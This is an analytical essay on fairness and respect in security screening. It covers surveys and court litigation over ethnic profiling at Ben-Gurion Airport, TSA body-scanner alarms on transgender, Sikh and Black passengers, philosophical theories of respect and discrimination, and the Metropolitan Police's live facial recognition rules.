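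Defenders of fast lanes can argue that anyone may apply, and that officers who spend less time on vetted travellers have more for everyone else. Dropping the application fee would answer the complaint about money, but it would not help people who fail the background check because of something in their past unrelated to aviation, or people who would rather not hand over more personal information for a shorter queue. If Gary Marx was right that influential people object to a bad practice once it affects them, moving frequent flyers and executives to a separate lane also deprives the remaining passengers of the allies most likely to get the ordinary lane improved.

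## How passengers at Ben-Gurion Airport judged their security checks

Researchers surveyed passengers at Ben-Gurion, Israel's main international airport, shortly after their security checks. These passengers were judging real checks, whereas respondents in the equity premium experiment had only imagined being searched or passed over. The researchers also compared Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel, whom officers often checked in very different ways.

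### The checks before the luggage reform

Israel set up its airport security system in 1968, after three members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked an El Al flight from Rome to Tel Aviv. The Israel Airports Authority employs the officers, but the Israel Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service, decides how they work. *Is It the What or the How?* (Jonathan-Zamir, Hasisi and Margalioth, 2016) describes the terminal checks as they were before the airport moved luggage screening out of public view.

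An officer first examined the passenger's passport and spent about thirty seconds asking questions, such as where she was flying, whether she had packed her bags alone and whether anyone had asked her to deliver anything. In earlier years the officer then gave her a coloured sticker. The colour probably showed her risk level, but its meaning changed from time to time and nobody explained it to her. Most passengers then went to check in.

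Passengers whom officers classed as high risk could face much more extensive checks. Several officers might question them in turn, first near the main queue and then perhaps in separate offices. Officers scanned each passenger's suitcase, emptied it onto a table in front of other passengers, checked each item and scanned the suitcase again. They took some passengers to a private room for a thorough body search. The process could last several hours, with long waits between stages, and officers did not usually explain its purpose or how long it would take. Passengers worried about missing their flights.

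Most of the passengers who went through this were Arab. The Airports Authority does not publicly acknowledge any ethnic element in its profiling, but officers could easily tell who was Arab. Hasisi and Weisburd (2011) point out in *Going beyond Ascribed Identities* that Arab and Jewish names differ, and that about 90 percent of Arab citizens live in mostly Arab communities, so officers can usually tell by asking where someone lives.

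Hasisi and Weisburd found a letter from an Arab student's father in the airport's complaint files from 2007. He wrote that officers had searched his son for over an hour, undressed him and forbidden him to carry a bag onto the plane. The father did not oppose security checks, but asked that officers conduct them "with respect, intelligence and courtesy". The airport replied that its staff had followed protocol, that religion had nothing to do with the procedures, and that every car entering the airport had to stop for examination. Even if all of this was true, it did not address his complaint, because officers can follow a protocol and still humiliate people if the protocol allows it.

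### Trust and opened suitcases in 2008

In August 2008, Hasisi and Weisburd's team surveyed 308 Jewish and 306 Arab citizens who had just passed through security. To compare the two groups, the team included far more Arab passengers than a simple random sample would have.

| | Jewish citizens | Arab citizens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the security inspectors | 85.4% | 64.7% |
| Felt that the check made the flight safer | 87.6% | 79.6% |
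| Said their treatment differed from other passengers' | 13.4% | 33.0% |
| Felt humiliated | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| Felt intimidated | 4.9% | 17.9% |
| Had a suitcase opened, or a companion's | 9.8% | 46.4% |

The article's text gives 5.5 percent as the share of all passengers who felt humiliated, but its table gives 5.5 percent for Jewish passengers only and 12.3 percent for all passengers. The table's overall figure is what one would expect from two groups of almost equal size.

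Most Arab passengers trusted the inspectors, and four in five thought the checks made them safer. The widest gap was in how officers handled suitcases. More Arab passengers had a suitcase opened than said officers had treated them differently, so at least about one in eight must have had the extra search without reporting different treatment. Passengers see little of what happens to others, so a survey of perceptions can understate how unequal a process is.

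Hasisi and Weisburd then used regression to estimate how much trust differed between Arab and Jewish passengers who were alike in other measured respects. On a five-point scale, Arab passengers scored 0.61 points lower on average. The gap fell to 0.46 after the researchers allowed for age, education, flying habits and similar factors, and for whether passengers thought Israel's situation justified the checks. It fell to 0.35 when they also allowed for how much safer the checks made passengers feel, and to 0.24 when they added whether passengers felt singled out, humiliated or intimidated. Adding whether officers had opened a suitcase reduced it to 0.12, which was too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

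The researchers concluded that Arab passengers trusted the inspectors less than Jewish passengers did, largely because of how the airport treated them and less because of the wider conflict over Israel's Jewish identity. The figures only partly support this. More than half of the reduction in the trust gap came before the researchers added any measure of treatment. The number of usable answers also dropped from 610 in the first model to 474 in the last, which made any remaining gap harder to detect. The result also does not rule out a role for ethnicity at the checkpoint, where officers opened suitcases almost five times as often for Arab passengers as for Jewish ones.

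The survey measured trust with a single statement, "I trust the security inspectors." About 60 percent of the people approached refused to take part, most saying they were in a hurry to reach the duty-free shops. Passengers whom officers had held longest had the least time left, so the survey may have missed some of the worst experiences. The survey also shows only correlation. Passengers who already distrusted the inspectors may have been quicker to feel humiliated by the same search. Hasisi and Weisburd acknowledged that only an experiment with randomly assigned checks could establish cause.

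### Tyler's account of standing in a group

*Ethnic profiling in airport screening* (Hasisi, Margalioth and Orgad, 2012) covers the 304 foreign passengers in the 2008 survey as well as the Israelis. Having a suitcase opened did not reduce the foreigners' trust. This suggests that the delay and repacking, which foreigners also faced, are not the only problem with a search.

The psychologist Tom Tyler has an explanation for such differences. Research by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, published in 1975, suggested that people value a fair procedure because it gives them some control, which should help make the outcome fair. In 1988 Tyler and Allan Lind argued that fair procedure also matters because people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to, and they judge whether a group values them by how its officials behave. If an official treats someone fairly, she can feel secure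 as a member even if the decision goes against her.

On Tyler's account, if officers empty an Arab citizen's suitcase in front of Jewish citizens, she has reason to doubt that the state regards her as an equal member. A tourist is not a member, so the same search would not raise that doubt. This fits the difference between Arab citizens and foreigners, but the survey did not test it against other explanations. The foreigners may have expected strict checks in Israel, or assumed that everyone had them.

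Tyler and Steven Blader later identified four things that lead people to judge a procedure fair: having a say, neutral decisions, treatment with dignity and respect, and signs that officials care about the people they deal with. The list combines parts of procedural and interpersonal fairness. If this account is right, polite officers should be able to prevent much of the harm that a search does. The next survey tested this prediction.

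### What courtesy did not remove

Jonathan-Zamir and colleagues surveyed 1,970 passengers in the summer of 2013 and October 2014: 660 Jewish citizens, 687 Arab citizens and 623 foreigners. They asked about four extra security measures. About 24 percent said officers had searched their suitcase or a companion's, 14 percent said part of the check took place away from other passengers, 9.5 percent said they were asked more than ten questions, and 5.3 percent said more than three officers questioned them.

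The published breakdown implies that about 43 percent of both Arab citizens and foreigners underwent at least one of these measures, compared with 12 percent of Jewish citizens. An Arab citizen who concluded from her check that the state treated her differently from its Jewish citizens would have been correct.

The researchers measured how hostile the process felt on a scale from 4 to 20, based on four statements about humiliation, threat, insensitivity and indifference. Most people gave low scores, and the average was 8.6. Three regression models, each using 1,257 passengers, estimated how many points each extra measure added to the score. Figures in italics are too small to distinguish from zero in this survey.

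| Extra measure | Model I: the four measures only | Model II: also allowing for passengers' background and views | Model III: also allowing for how officers behaved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than ten questions | 1.05 | *0.51* | *0.04* |
| More than three officers | 1.11 | *0.43* | *0.00* |
| Suitcase opened and searched | 1.53 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Check in a separate area | 1.64 | 1.11 | 0.72 |

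In the third model, Jonathan-Zamir and colleagues added passengers' ratings of whether officers had been polite, caring, fair and impartial, and whether they had treated them like everyone else. These ratings predicted how hostile passengers found the process better than anything else in the survey. Long questioning and a series of officers had already stopped making a measurable difference in the second model. In the third, passengers who had gone through the suitcase search or been taken to the separate area still found the process more hostile than others who rated the officers equally well.

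The remaining effects are modest on a scale that spans 16 points, and courtesy still matters in the model. A passenger whose suitcase was searched would be expected to feel no more hostility than one whose suitcase was not, if the searched passenger rated the officers about two points higher on an index from 6 to 30. The model assumes that a search adds the same amount of hostility whether the officers were kind or rude, so it cannot show whether an exceptionally considerate search would be harmless.

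A few extra questions in the main queue look much like the ordinary check to passengers and onlookers, but leading someone away or spreading her belongings on a table visibly singles her out. The researchers suggest that this may explain why courtesy did not remove the effects of these two measures. They add that some passengers may consider their selection unfair however officers behave afterwards. Politeness would not resolve that complaint, because it would be about equal procedure.

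The 2013–14 results also weaken the conclusion that Hasisi and Weisburd drew from the earlier survey. In the second model, Arab citizens scored 1.68 points higher on hostility than Jewish citizens with similar backgrounds and the same extra measures. Allowing for officers' behaviour reduced the difference only to 1.44. Jonathan-Zamir and colleagues write that Arab passengers "inherently" judge the process as more hostile, but the survey cannot establish that. The researchers did not ask about full body searches, to avoid causing unease, and the survey could not capture years of earlier checks, so either might account for some of the difference.

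The survey did not measure whether passengers had a say. The researchers thought this element of Tyler's account did not apply to airports, partly because officers ask every passenger where she is going and who packed her bag. But answering these questions gives her no say in whether officers empty her suitcase. She would have a say if she could explain why an item was in her luggage before they decided to take her aside, or ask a supervisor to reconsider. The survey cannot show how much difference that would make.

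*Closing the Gap* (2020) used a survey of the same size at the airport to study passengers' willingness to cooperate with security staff by following instructions and passing on information. Muslim citizens were less willing than all other passengers. After the researchers adjusted for how legitimate and fair passengers considered the checks, Muslim citizens were more willing than Jewish citizens. Fairer checks may increase cooperation, but the adjusted comparison does not establish this, because it is between Muslim and Jewish passengers who already thought equally well of airport security. Muslim passengers who think well of it despite being searched more often may be unusually well disposed towards the authorities. The survey also measured stated willingness, which may differ from how passengers would behave.

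### The High Court petition

In 2007 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the country's Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, to stop airports from using ethnicity to decide how thoroughly to check citizens. The petition, HCJ 4797/07, remained before the court for almost eight years. The judgment in *Association for Civil Rights in Israel v. Airports Authority* recounts the petition's history.

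In March 2011 the judges ordered the state to explain why it should not screen all citizens by equal, relevant and uniform criteria. They later wrote that they doubted that a security profile could legitimately rely on ethnic group alone, though they did not rule that officers used such a profile. In May 2011 the defence minister signed a certificate that kept the details of the screening rules secret. The state then presented those details to the judges without the Association present, so the Association had to argue its case without seeing them.

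The state maintained that most Arab citizens went through quick, simple screening and that officers relied on a mix of criteria. The surveys are compatible with both claims, since more than half of the Arab passengers in 2013–14 had none of the four extra measures, and a mix of criteria can include ethnicity.

Meanwhile, the airport was installing a system to scan all checked luggage in a closed area, without the owners present. The state told the court that the system had begun operating in the main terminal in March 2014, but senior airport officials told Jonathan-Zamir and colleagues that it was not yet operable during the researchers' October 2014 survey. The state also bought scanning gates to reduce the need for physical searches of passengers.

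In March 2015 the court dismissed the petition without deciding whether the use of ethnicity was lawful. The judges found that the authorities had made substantial progress towards more equal screening and should have time to complete the changes and collect data on their effects. They left the Association free to return to court if the changes failed, and ordered the state to pay it 30,000 shekels in costs because the petition had helped bring about the reforms.

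The judges also mentioned screening everyone strictly. The state argued that this would do extreme harm to airport operations and make security less effective. Yet it had told the court that Uvda, an airport serving only international flights, already screened every passenger strictly. Most of Uvda's passengers were foreigners. This shows that the state was willing to accept strict, uniform checks in at least one place, though not that a far busier airport could do the same.

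### Whether hidden checks are fairer

In a later study, *Mitigating the consequences of invasive security practices*, Hasisi, Margalioth, Jonathan-Zamir and colleagues (2021) examined a reform at Ben-Gurion that eliminated a practice their earlier research had linked to significant emotional harm. The description fits the public search of suitcases. They found that removing the practice was highly effective in improving how Arab citizens felt.

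This is stronger evidence than the earlier surveys because it covers what happened when the airport changed a practice. But it was a quasi-experiment, in which the researchers did not assign passengers to the old or new checks at random, so other changes at the airport, such as the scanning gates, could have contributed to the result. The finding is also about how passengers felt, and they could feel better about a process that still selected them by ethnicity.

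Whether the new luggage system is more equal depends on how officers choose which bags to open. If the machine scans every bag in the same way and officers open only those with a suspicious image, who owns a bag does not affect how it is treated, and the process is more equal as well as more discreet. But if a passenger's risk grade determines how closely officers examine her bag, the search is still unequal and only its location has changed. The judges, who had seen classified information, wrote that the distinction between bags rested on "technological indicators". This is some reason to think the system works in the more equal way, but nobody outside the security services and the court can check.

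Jonathan-Zamir and colleagues write that the system makes treatment look equal "at least on the surface", while officers search belongings without the owner present and use secret criteria. The Association argued that distinguishing between citizens by ethnicity violates their dignity and equality even when nobody sees it. It also pointed out that the new system did not change how passengers are questioned or how their hand luggage is inspected.

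Hiding a search, even an unequal one, improves interpersonal fairness because strangers no longer see a passenger's underwear or wonder whether she is a terrorist. But informational fairness gets worse, since she may not know that officers opened her suitcase and therefore can't ask why or complain. Inequality also becomes harder to prove. Hasisi and Weisburd could compare 10 percent with 46 percent only because passengers had watched officers open their suitcases. Once officers open them underground, researchers can't repeat the comparison by surveying passengers at the departure gate, and only the people whose conduct is in question can count the searches. To be fair as well as discreet, an airport could publish how often officers open the luggage of Jewish and Arab citizens without revealing what triggers a search.

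Complaints continued after the luggage reform. Al-Monitor (2019) quotes a response assuring an ambassador, in a dispute over a vehicle check, that inspections at Ben-Gurion are equal regardless of race, religion and sex. The article's writer thought that almost every Arab citizen would ridicule this and could describe at least one humiliating check. The airport had given the student's father much the same assurance twelve years earlier. Neither the response to the ambassador nor the article gives figures on how often officers now stop each group.

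Replacing human suspicion with automatic criteria does not necessarily end unequal checks. Amir and Kotef (2018) argue in *In-secure identities* that screening methods designed to remove racial profiling now sort people by whether they count as "normal". People who deviate from that norm then get extra checks, even though nobody intended to target them.

### Expressive harm

If a search hurts mainly because of what it means to the person searched, some of the blame may lie with the society that gave it that meaning. Risse and Zeckhauser (2004) use this idea in *Racial Profiling*, a qualified defence of profiling. They call a harm expressive when it occurs primarily because of harm attached to other practices or events. A neo-Nazi march through a neighbourhood where Holocaust survivors live does expressive harm because of what the Nazis did. Torture is not an expressive harm, because it hurts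 whatever else has happened.

Risse and Zeckhauser argue that much of the harm of racial profiling is expressive, and support this with two thought experiments about the United States. They conjecture that police use of race would cause no resentment, hurt or loss of trust if there were no racism, and that banning profiling while racism remained would not significantly reduce those feelings. The harm that profiling itself adds may therefore be small, and in some circumstances its benefits could outweigh that harm. They assume that profiling reduces crime, and they condemn police abuse and any screening of minorities beyond what an investigation needs.

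The Ben-Gurion findings bear on both conjectures but test neither directly. Searching foreign passengers' suitcases did not reduce their trust, which gives some support to the first. The quasi-experiment counts against the second, because Arab citizens felt considerably better once the airport stopped a single practice, even though the conflict between Jews and Arabs continued. Risse and Zeckhauser could reply that the reform changed how officers conducted searches without necessarily ending profiling, and that passengers may feel better about an airport while resenting the state as much as before. That reply is fair, but it also means that the airport could prevent some of the harm before the wider conflict ends.

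The philosopher Annabelle Lever objected to their argument in *Why Racial Profiling Is Hard to Justify* (2005) and *What's Wrong with Racial Profiling?* (2007). She argues that profiling adds to racism as well as reflecting it, because it encourages people to see Black citizens as likely criminals and may discourage Black people from living or working in white neighbourhoods. If profiling helps to maintain an injustice, that injustice is not just background to it. Lever also doubts that white people would calmly accept being profiled. They might not mind if the police classed them as white, but they would probably mind being classed as especially prone to crime.

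Lever's other objection concerns how to weigh a harm once everyone agrees on its cause. She uses the philosopher Sally Haslanger's example of a hospital that is short of sterile gloves. Patients with weak immune systems should get special consideration, because an infection that is minor for others could kill them. Similarly, Lever argues, existing racism makes the harms of profiling harder to bear and harder to justify. Risse and Zeckhauser treat existing racism as a reason to attribute less harm to profiling, while Lever treats it as a reason to give more weight to whatever harm profiling does. She concludes that police should not profile by race as a normal practice, though exceptional circumstances might justify it. Hosein (2018) also relies heavily on history and social context, arguing that profiling African Americans or Muslims is impermissible while profiling white men may be permissible.

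Lever's view of the background is more convincing at Ben-Gurion. The state runs the checks and is also a party to the strained relationship that makes them hurtful, so it can hardly discount the harm as something others caused. Officers were also responsible for choosing to empty suitcases in front of a queue, whatever the history.

Risse and Zeckhauser's own conditions are also hard to meet at Ben-Gurion. They distinguish resentment at having one's identity treated as suspicious from resentment at being treated as a member of a group, and think the police can often ease the second kind by explaining why they use the group. They require that everybody know the reasoning behind profiling and understand that being checked because of one's group does not make one a suspect. At Ben-Gurion the defence minister's certificate kept the rules secret, and the Airports Authority maintains that ethnicity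 plays no part, so it cannot explain to Arab passengers why it uses their ethnicity.

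## Body scanners and the passengers they flag for gender, hair or dress

Officers at Ben-Gurion decided which passengers to take aside, but officers at American airports often take someone aside because a body scanner has raised an alarm. The scanner has no record of the passenger's name, religion or ethnicity, yet transgender people, people with certain kinds of hair and people who cover their heads report that it flags them repeatedly.

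### From scan to pat-down

The passenger stands in a booth with both arms above her head while an antenna sweeps around her. It sends out millimetre waves, which pass through clothing and bounce off skin and solid objects, and a computer uses the reflections to map the surface of her body. Recognition software then checks the map for anything that might be a weapon or an explosive. If it finds something, a screen marks the suspicious area, such as the head, chest or groin, on a generic outline of a person. An officer pats down that area and sometimes tests for traces of explosives. According to the TSA, nobody looks at an image of the passenger's actual body.

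Until 2023 the officer also had to set the machine for one of two body shapes, by looking at each approaching passenger and pressing a blue button for male or a pink one for female. Quinan (2024) points out in *Biometric Technologies Gendered Subjectivities and Artistic Resistance* that this required screeners to interpret every traveller's gender. The design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock said in a talk, Public Books' *Designing AI with Justice*, that most transgender people know about this step but many other people do not.

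The TSA does not disclose how the scanner software distinguishes a threat from a body. The National Center for Transgender Equality's guide for travellers, *Know Your Rights*, explains that the software can flag body contours as anomalies if they are not typical for the person's gender. Chest binders and prostheses also commonly trigger alarms.

### Who sets off the alarm

Costanza-Chock, who is transgender and nonbinary and uses the pronoun "they", begins *Design Justice, AI, and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (2021) in a security line at Detroit's airport in June 2017. The scanner nearly always flags them, MIT News reports, and they expected an "embarrassing, uncomfortable, and perhaps humiliating search". Trippin's *A Guide to Navigating Airport Security When You're Trans or Non-Binary* quotes their explanation that their body's contours "differ from the statistical norm of female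 bodies". The software may flag the groin if the officer presses the pink button, for female, or the chest if the officer presses the blue one, for male.

One person's account cannot show how common this is, but Costanza-Chock was already dreading the search while standing in line, and a count of alarms would miss that harm.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, visited four airports and held 12 discussion groups with TSA officers. In *Aviation Security* (2022), it reported that supervisors at every airport and officers in every group had seen scanners alarm frequently on passengers who were transgender, wore religious headwear or had coarse hair. The officers said that the machines could not adequately screen coarse hair or heavy braids, so some Black women set them off. A representative of the Sikh Coalition told a House committee in 2019 that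 turbans virtually guarantee Sikhs extra screening. Repeatedly seeing Sikhs set off a supposedly neutral machine reinforces other passengers' stereotype that Sikhs are dangerous.

Some officers denied that this was discrimination. They said the machine reacts to anything its algorithm treats as non-standard, whatever the passenger's race or religion, and that they must pat down everyone whose alarm they cannot otherwise resolve. Baggy clothes and sequins set it off too. The officers are right that these steps are the same for everybody, so the procedure meets at least a simple test of equal process. But a passenger in sequins can wear a plain shirt next time, while a Sikh man would have to give up a religious practice and a transgender passenger cannot travel in a different body.

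The officers are also right that if the scanner cannot see through a thick braid, silencing the alarm would let people hide things there. The alarm then means only that the scanner could not rule out a threat, although onlookers may take it to mean more.

### What the records can show

Nobody knows how much more often the scanner flags these groups. When GAO investigated, the TSA did not collect data from all its airports on the number of alarms, the part of the body flagged or the passengers who set them off, so an auditor could not calculate a false alarm rate for any group. GAO's interviews were not a representative sample either.

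Complaints are a poor measure of how often passengers have problems at screening. GAO counted 34,542 complaints of discrimination from 2016 to 2021, and race was the most common ground every year. In 2021 the TSA received about nine complaints per million passengers. In the 2015 U.S. Transgender Survey, 43 percent of respondents who had been through airport security in the past year reported at least one problem there related to their gender. GAO's figures imply that about 6,300 respondents had such a problem, nearly fifty times the 131 complaints about transgender screening that the TSA received from the whole country the following year.

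The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different years and the survey counted problems besides scanner alarms. The travellers' guide says that transgender people get through security without incident most of the time. But these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Advocacy groups told GAO that passengers often did not know how to complain or did not expect a complaint to achieve anything. Passengers had 180 days to file a complaint, but airports could delete the video evidence after 14 days.

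A speaker before the U.S. Congress (2019) criticised the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, for being "pleased to note" that GAO had identified only 3,700 civil rights complaints over two and a half years. GAO had found potential signs of discrimination in more than 1,000 of them.

### New software and new rules

In June 2022 the TSA clarified that officers could rescan a passenger before resorting to a pat-down if the scanner flagged the passenger's chest or groin and the passenger said the officer had pressed the wrong button. Staff had previously given GAO conflicting accounts of whether they could do this. Congress also provided $18.6 million for new software, according to the TSA (2022). Officers using it press a single "scan" button for everyone.

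By June 2023 the new software was running at about 340 airports. The TSA told GAO that at about 20 sampled airports, half as many passengers received a pat-down as in the previous year's assessment. The decrease lasted through fiscal year 2024, and the TSA planned further updates for 2026 that had reduced alarms in tests.

That is a large improvement for passengers as a whole, but it may not have made the process more equal. If pat-downs fell by half in every group, a group that officers had searched three times as often as others would still be searched three times as often. If most of the drop came from fewer alarms over sequins and baggy shirts, that ratio would have grown. GAO has kept open its recommendation that the TSA assess whether screening complies with the TSA's own policies against discrimination.

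The rules for pat-downs then moved in the other direction. In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order recognising only two unchangeable sexes. Until then, the TSA had assigned officers according to their gender identity, and the travellers' guide said that female officers should search transgender women. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, in a story carried by WSB-TV, describe a new policy that bases pat-downs on the "biological sex" of both traveller and officer and bars transgender officers from carrying them out. A transgender woman who sets off the scanner could therefore face a search by a man. To apply the policy, an officer has to judge a traveller's sex, which the new software had made unnecessary at the scanner.

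The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS promulgates final rule to replace "gender" with "sex" in TSA regulations* records the matching change of wording in May 2025. However, the Transgender Law Center's *Traveling While Trans* (2026) reports that the TSA has not recently told officers to scrutinise gender markers on identity documents, and that documents marked "X" remain valid.

In *Mittereder v. Mullin et al Amended Complaint* (2026), TSA officer Danielle Mittereder argues that the agency barred her from core duties solely because she is transgender. In December 2026 a federal judge found that the agency had discriminated against her because of her sex and left the damages to a jury, as Davis (2026) reports in *Judge Finds TSA Discriminated Against Trans Officer in Landmark Ruling*. The government had cited only four complaints among more than 500 million passengers, according to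 Schlappig (2026) in *Judge Rules Transgender TSA Agents Can Perform Pat Downs*. CLG News' *Biden-appointed judge orders DHS to let transgender TSA officer pat down women* (2026), a repost of a Fox News report, notes that the ruling applies only to Mittereder. The ruling also concerns employment, so it does not settle who may search a transgender passenger.

Supporters of the 2025 policy can also appeal to respect, because a pat-down is intimate and a woman may reasonably care who touches her. But a transgender woman may care just as much, and her wishes don't count under the policy.

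### What respect asks of a checkpoint

The guide encourages travellers to complain when the scanner flags their own bodies, even if the officers were polite and followed the rules. Such a complaint needs a basis other than discourtesy or unequal procedure. Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues (2022), in *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems*, propose respect as a design aim alongside fairness. They take fairness to be mainly about how benefits and punishments are distributed, and respect to be about how people regard one another and act on that regard. In their view, a system can be fair in some sense and still be coercive or exploitative, and engineers trying to turn ethical principles into code may lose sight of individual people.

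Much of the philosophical discussion goes back to a distinction that Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements, and people can earn it or lose it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact when deciding how to act, and everyone is owed it equally for being a person. Passengers at a checkpoint are owed recognition respect. A traveller with a clean record may pose less risk and so need less searching, but she has no better claim than anyone else to privacy during a search.

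Robin Dillon's idea of care respect pays more attention to the particular person. She argues that respect involves responding to people's needs and "recognizing our power to make and unmake each other as persons". The TSA offers something like this through TSA Cares, which can provide a trained officer to help a passenger through security. The agency asks passengers to request help 72 hours before the flight, and few use the service for transgender or religious issues. Staff suggested to GAO that transgender passengers may not want to draw attention to themselves. Unrequested help can also be disrespectful. Seymour and colleagues give the example of guiding a visually impaired person without asking, which may be considerate but takes control away from them.

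Deborah Hellman's theory explains why an alarm over a turban may be worse than an alarm over sequins, even if the pat-downs are identical. She argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans depends on its social meaning and the power of whoever does it, not on what the officer intended or how the passenger felt. A crowd that already associates turbans with terrorism may see the alarm as confirmation, but sequins have no such association. Her account is close to Risse and Zeckhauser's idea of expressive harm, except that she thinks a passenger can be demeaned without being hurt. The theory is difficult to apply when people disagree about what a practice means. For example, the Sikh Coalition saw a public accusation in what the officers who spoke to GAO considered an unresolved alarm.

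Benjamin Eidelson argues that the wrong lies in failing to treat people as individuals. In his account, treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own life, and recognizing that they can make their own choices. The theory fits the old button and the 2025 policy well, since both let an official's classification override how a passenger has chosen to live. It fits coarse hair less well, because having such hair is not a choice. But Eidelson also considers it disrespectful to give someone's interests less weight than they deserve. The scanner's developers would have shown this kind of disrespect if they accepted poor performance on Black women's hair when they would have fixed the same problem for other passengers. The evidence about alarms cannot show whether they did this.

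### Can respect be shared out?

People who define fairness by how goods are distributed can answer that respect is one of those goods. Rawls's list of such goods includes the social bases of self-respect, the public conditions that help people feel that their lives and plans are worthwhile. He thought equal rights and liberties were the most important of these conditions. On this view, if a scanner repeatedly embarrasses Sikhs, they get less than their fair share of these conditions.

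This reply is practical for auditors, who can count how often officers search members of each group in public but cannot directly count failures of respect. It also explains why one search matters less than repeated searches over a lifetime.

But a passenger can keep her self-respect even when an officer fails to respect her. If she is confident, she may laugh off a degrading search, and the officer will still have treated her badly. It is also odd to think of respect as something an airport could redistribute. If officers searched fewer Sikhs in public and more Methodists, public searches would be spread more evenly, but nobody would be treated with more respect during a search. A defender of Rawls could reasonably reply that this misreads him, because his equal liberties are not a fixed stock to be divided. Providing the social bases of self-respect would then largely consist in treating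 each person properly. This reply keeps the language of distribution but relies on an account of respect to define what is distributed.

### A checkpoint that humiliates everyone

Suppose an airport installs a scanner that flags every passenger's groin. An officer searches each passenger in front of the queue, using the same words and taking the same time. The airport's director and the minister who approved the scanner go through it too, and everyone feels equally humiliated. The false alarm rate is the same for every group, and those in charge accept the treatment they impose on others.

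Hellman's and Eidelson's theories barely apply to this airport, because they are about discrimination and the airport does not treat some people worse than others. Darwall's recognition respect still applies. Each passenger has a non-comparative complaint, in Feinberg's sense, that the airport degraded her without a good enough reason. Her complaint would be weaker if nothing else could keep bombs off aircraft, since giving a person proper weight does not always mean sparing her such treatment. If a hand-held detector would have worked as well, the airport has no defence.

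Someone who thinks fairness is about distribution could still object to this airport. She could say that everybody should have at least a decent minimum of good treatment, and that here everybody falls below it. The thought experiment therefore refutes only the view that equal shares are enough. But she still has to say where the minimum lies, which requires some idea of how it is acceptable to treat a person.

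The assumption that everyone feels equally humiliated may also be unrealistic. People undress together in changing rooms without much distress, and at Ben-Gurion Airport, the measures that passengers still found hostile after controlling for officers' courtesy were those that visibly singled them out. Searching everybody would probably make each search less humiliating, but being touched on the groin by a stranger would still do some harm.

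The TSA had a mild version of this problem when it first tried the single button at two airports and groin pat-downs increased. Officials said they had fixed this and that later tests found no statistically significant increase. The early version would have removed an unequal step from the procedure but led to more intimate searches.

### Building for respect

The phrase "give proper weight to the fact that someone is a person" is too vague on its own for an engineer to build from, but a designer can turn it into decisions about a scanner.

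| Design choice | What it does for passengers | Cost or difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One scan setting for everyone | Officers no longer guess a passenger's gender at the scanner | $18.6 million for the software change, and more groin pat-downs in early tests |
| A second scan before a pat-down (with the old software) | A passenger can correct the officer's guess and may avoid an intimate search | Extra time, and the passenger has to disclose her gender |
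| Letting passengers pat down their own headwear | Nobody else has to handle a religious garment | The officer must also use a hand-held detector and test the passenger's hands for explosives |
| A generic outline on the screen | Nobody sees the passenger's body under her clothes | The officer cannot see what caused the alarm and may have to search for it |

The last row involves a conflict because the outline protects everyone's privacy, but an officer who could see a detailed image might recognise a harmless braid or prosthesis without touching it. Respect does not settle which intrusion is worse, and passengers may disagree. An airport could let them choose between the two. The TSA already lets passengers opt out of the scanner, but they then receive a thorough pat-down, so opting out does not help someone who wants to avoid one.

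A more respectful design may sometimes reduce security very little. *The TSA's Technology Is Discriminating Against Trans People*, in Pacific Standard, reports that the creator of the scanning technology called the gender button unnecessary and ineffective. Others in the article defended the button, arguing that safety should come before identity politics, but if the creator was right, safety was never a good reason to keep it.

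Like respect, "equal error rates" is a vague standard until a designer decides which errors and which groups to compare. At this checkpoint, the comparison would also intrude on passengers. To find out whether the new software still flags transgender people more often, the TSA would have to know which passengers are transgender, and officers could hardly ask at the scanner without repeating the harm. An anonymous, voluntary survey after the checkpoint would be less intrusive, but it would miss people who did not want to answer.

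## Live facial recognition on London's streets

Unlike an airline passenger at a checkpoint, a person walking through London can have her face checked without noticing. The Metropolitan Police, or Met, uses live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a stored set of pictures of people it wants to find. The force first tried the technology in 2016 and made it part of ordinary policing in January 2020. The cameras have mostly been mobile, but Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports plans for permanent ones on Oxford Street from December 2026.

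### From watchlist to stop

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe the rules for live facial recognition that the Met adopted in September 2024. Officers must apply in writing to use the cameras, and only for one of three purposes: watching a hotspot for crime or missing people, protecting vital infrastructure or a public event, or looking for someone whom specific intelligence places at a particular location. The authorising officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would work, or if the deployment would interfere with people's rights more than its benefits justify.

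Most of the legal dispute has been about crime hotspots. The Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to opposite corner. Analysts score each hexagon by the number of crimes there over three years, how harmful they were and how many days they fell on, then adjust for the scores of its neighbours. A hexagon is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the speed at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for its local command unit, one of the Met's policing areas. Officers may also use intelligence and "operational experience" to identify hotspots. They can place cameras inside a hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres.

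Officers then compile the watchlist. For a crime hotspot, it can include people suspected of the kinds of offence common there, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, and offenders under public-protection supervision. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that intervened in the court case, calculated that watchlists listed 15,537 people on average between September 2024 and May 2025.

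As people walk past, the software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to the faces on the watchlist. If no score passes a set threshold, the software deletes the numbers at once, and the operator sees only a blurred face. If a score does, the software raises an alert, and a trained officer compares the two pictures. The Met generally expects officers to approach the person then, but an alert alone is not enough reason to detain, search or arrest anyone. Officers delete the watchlist within 24 hours.

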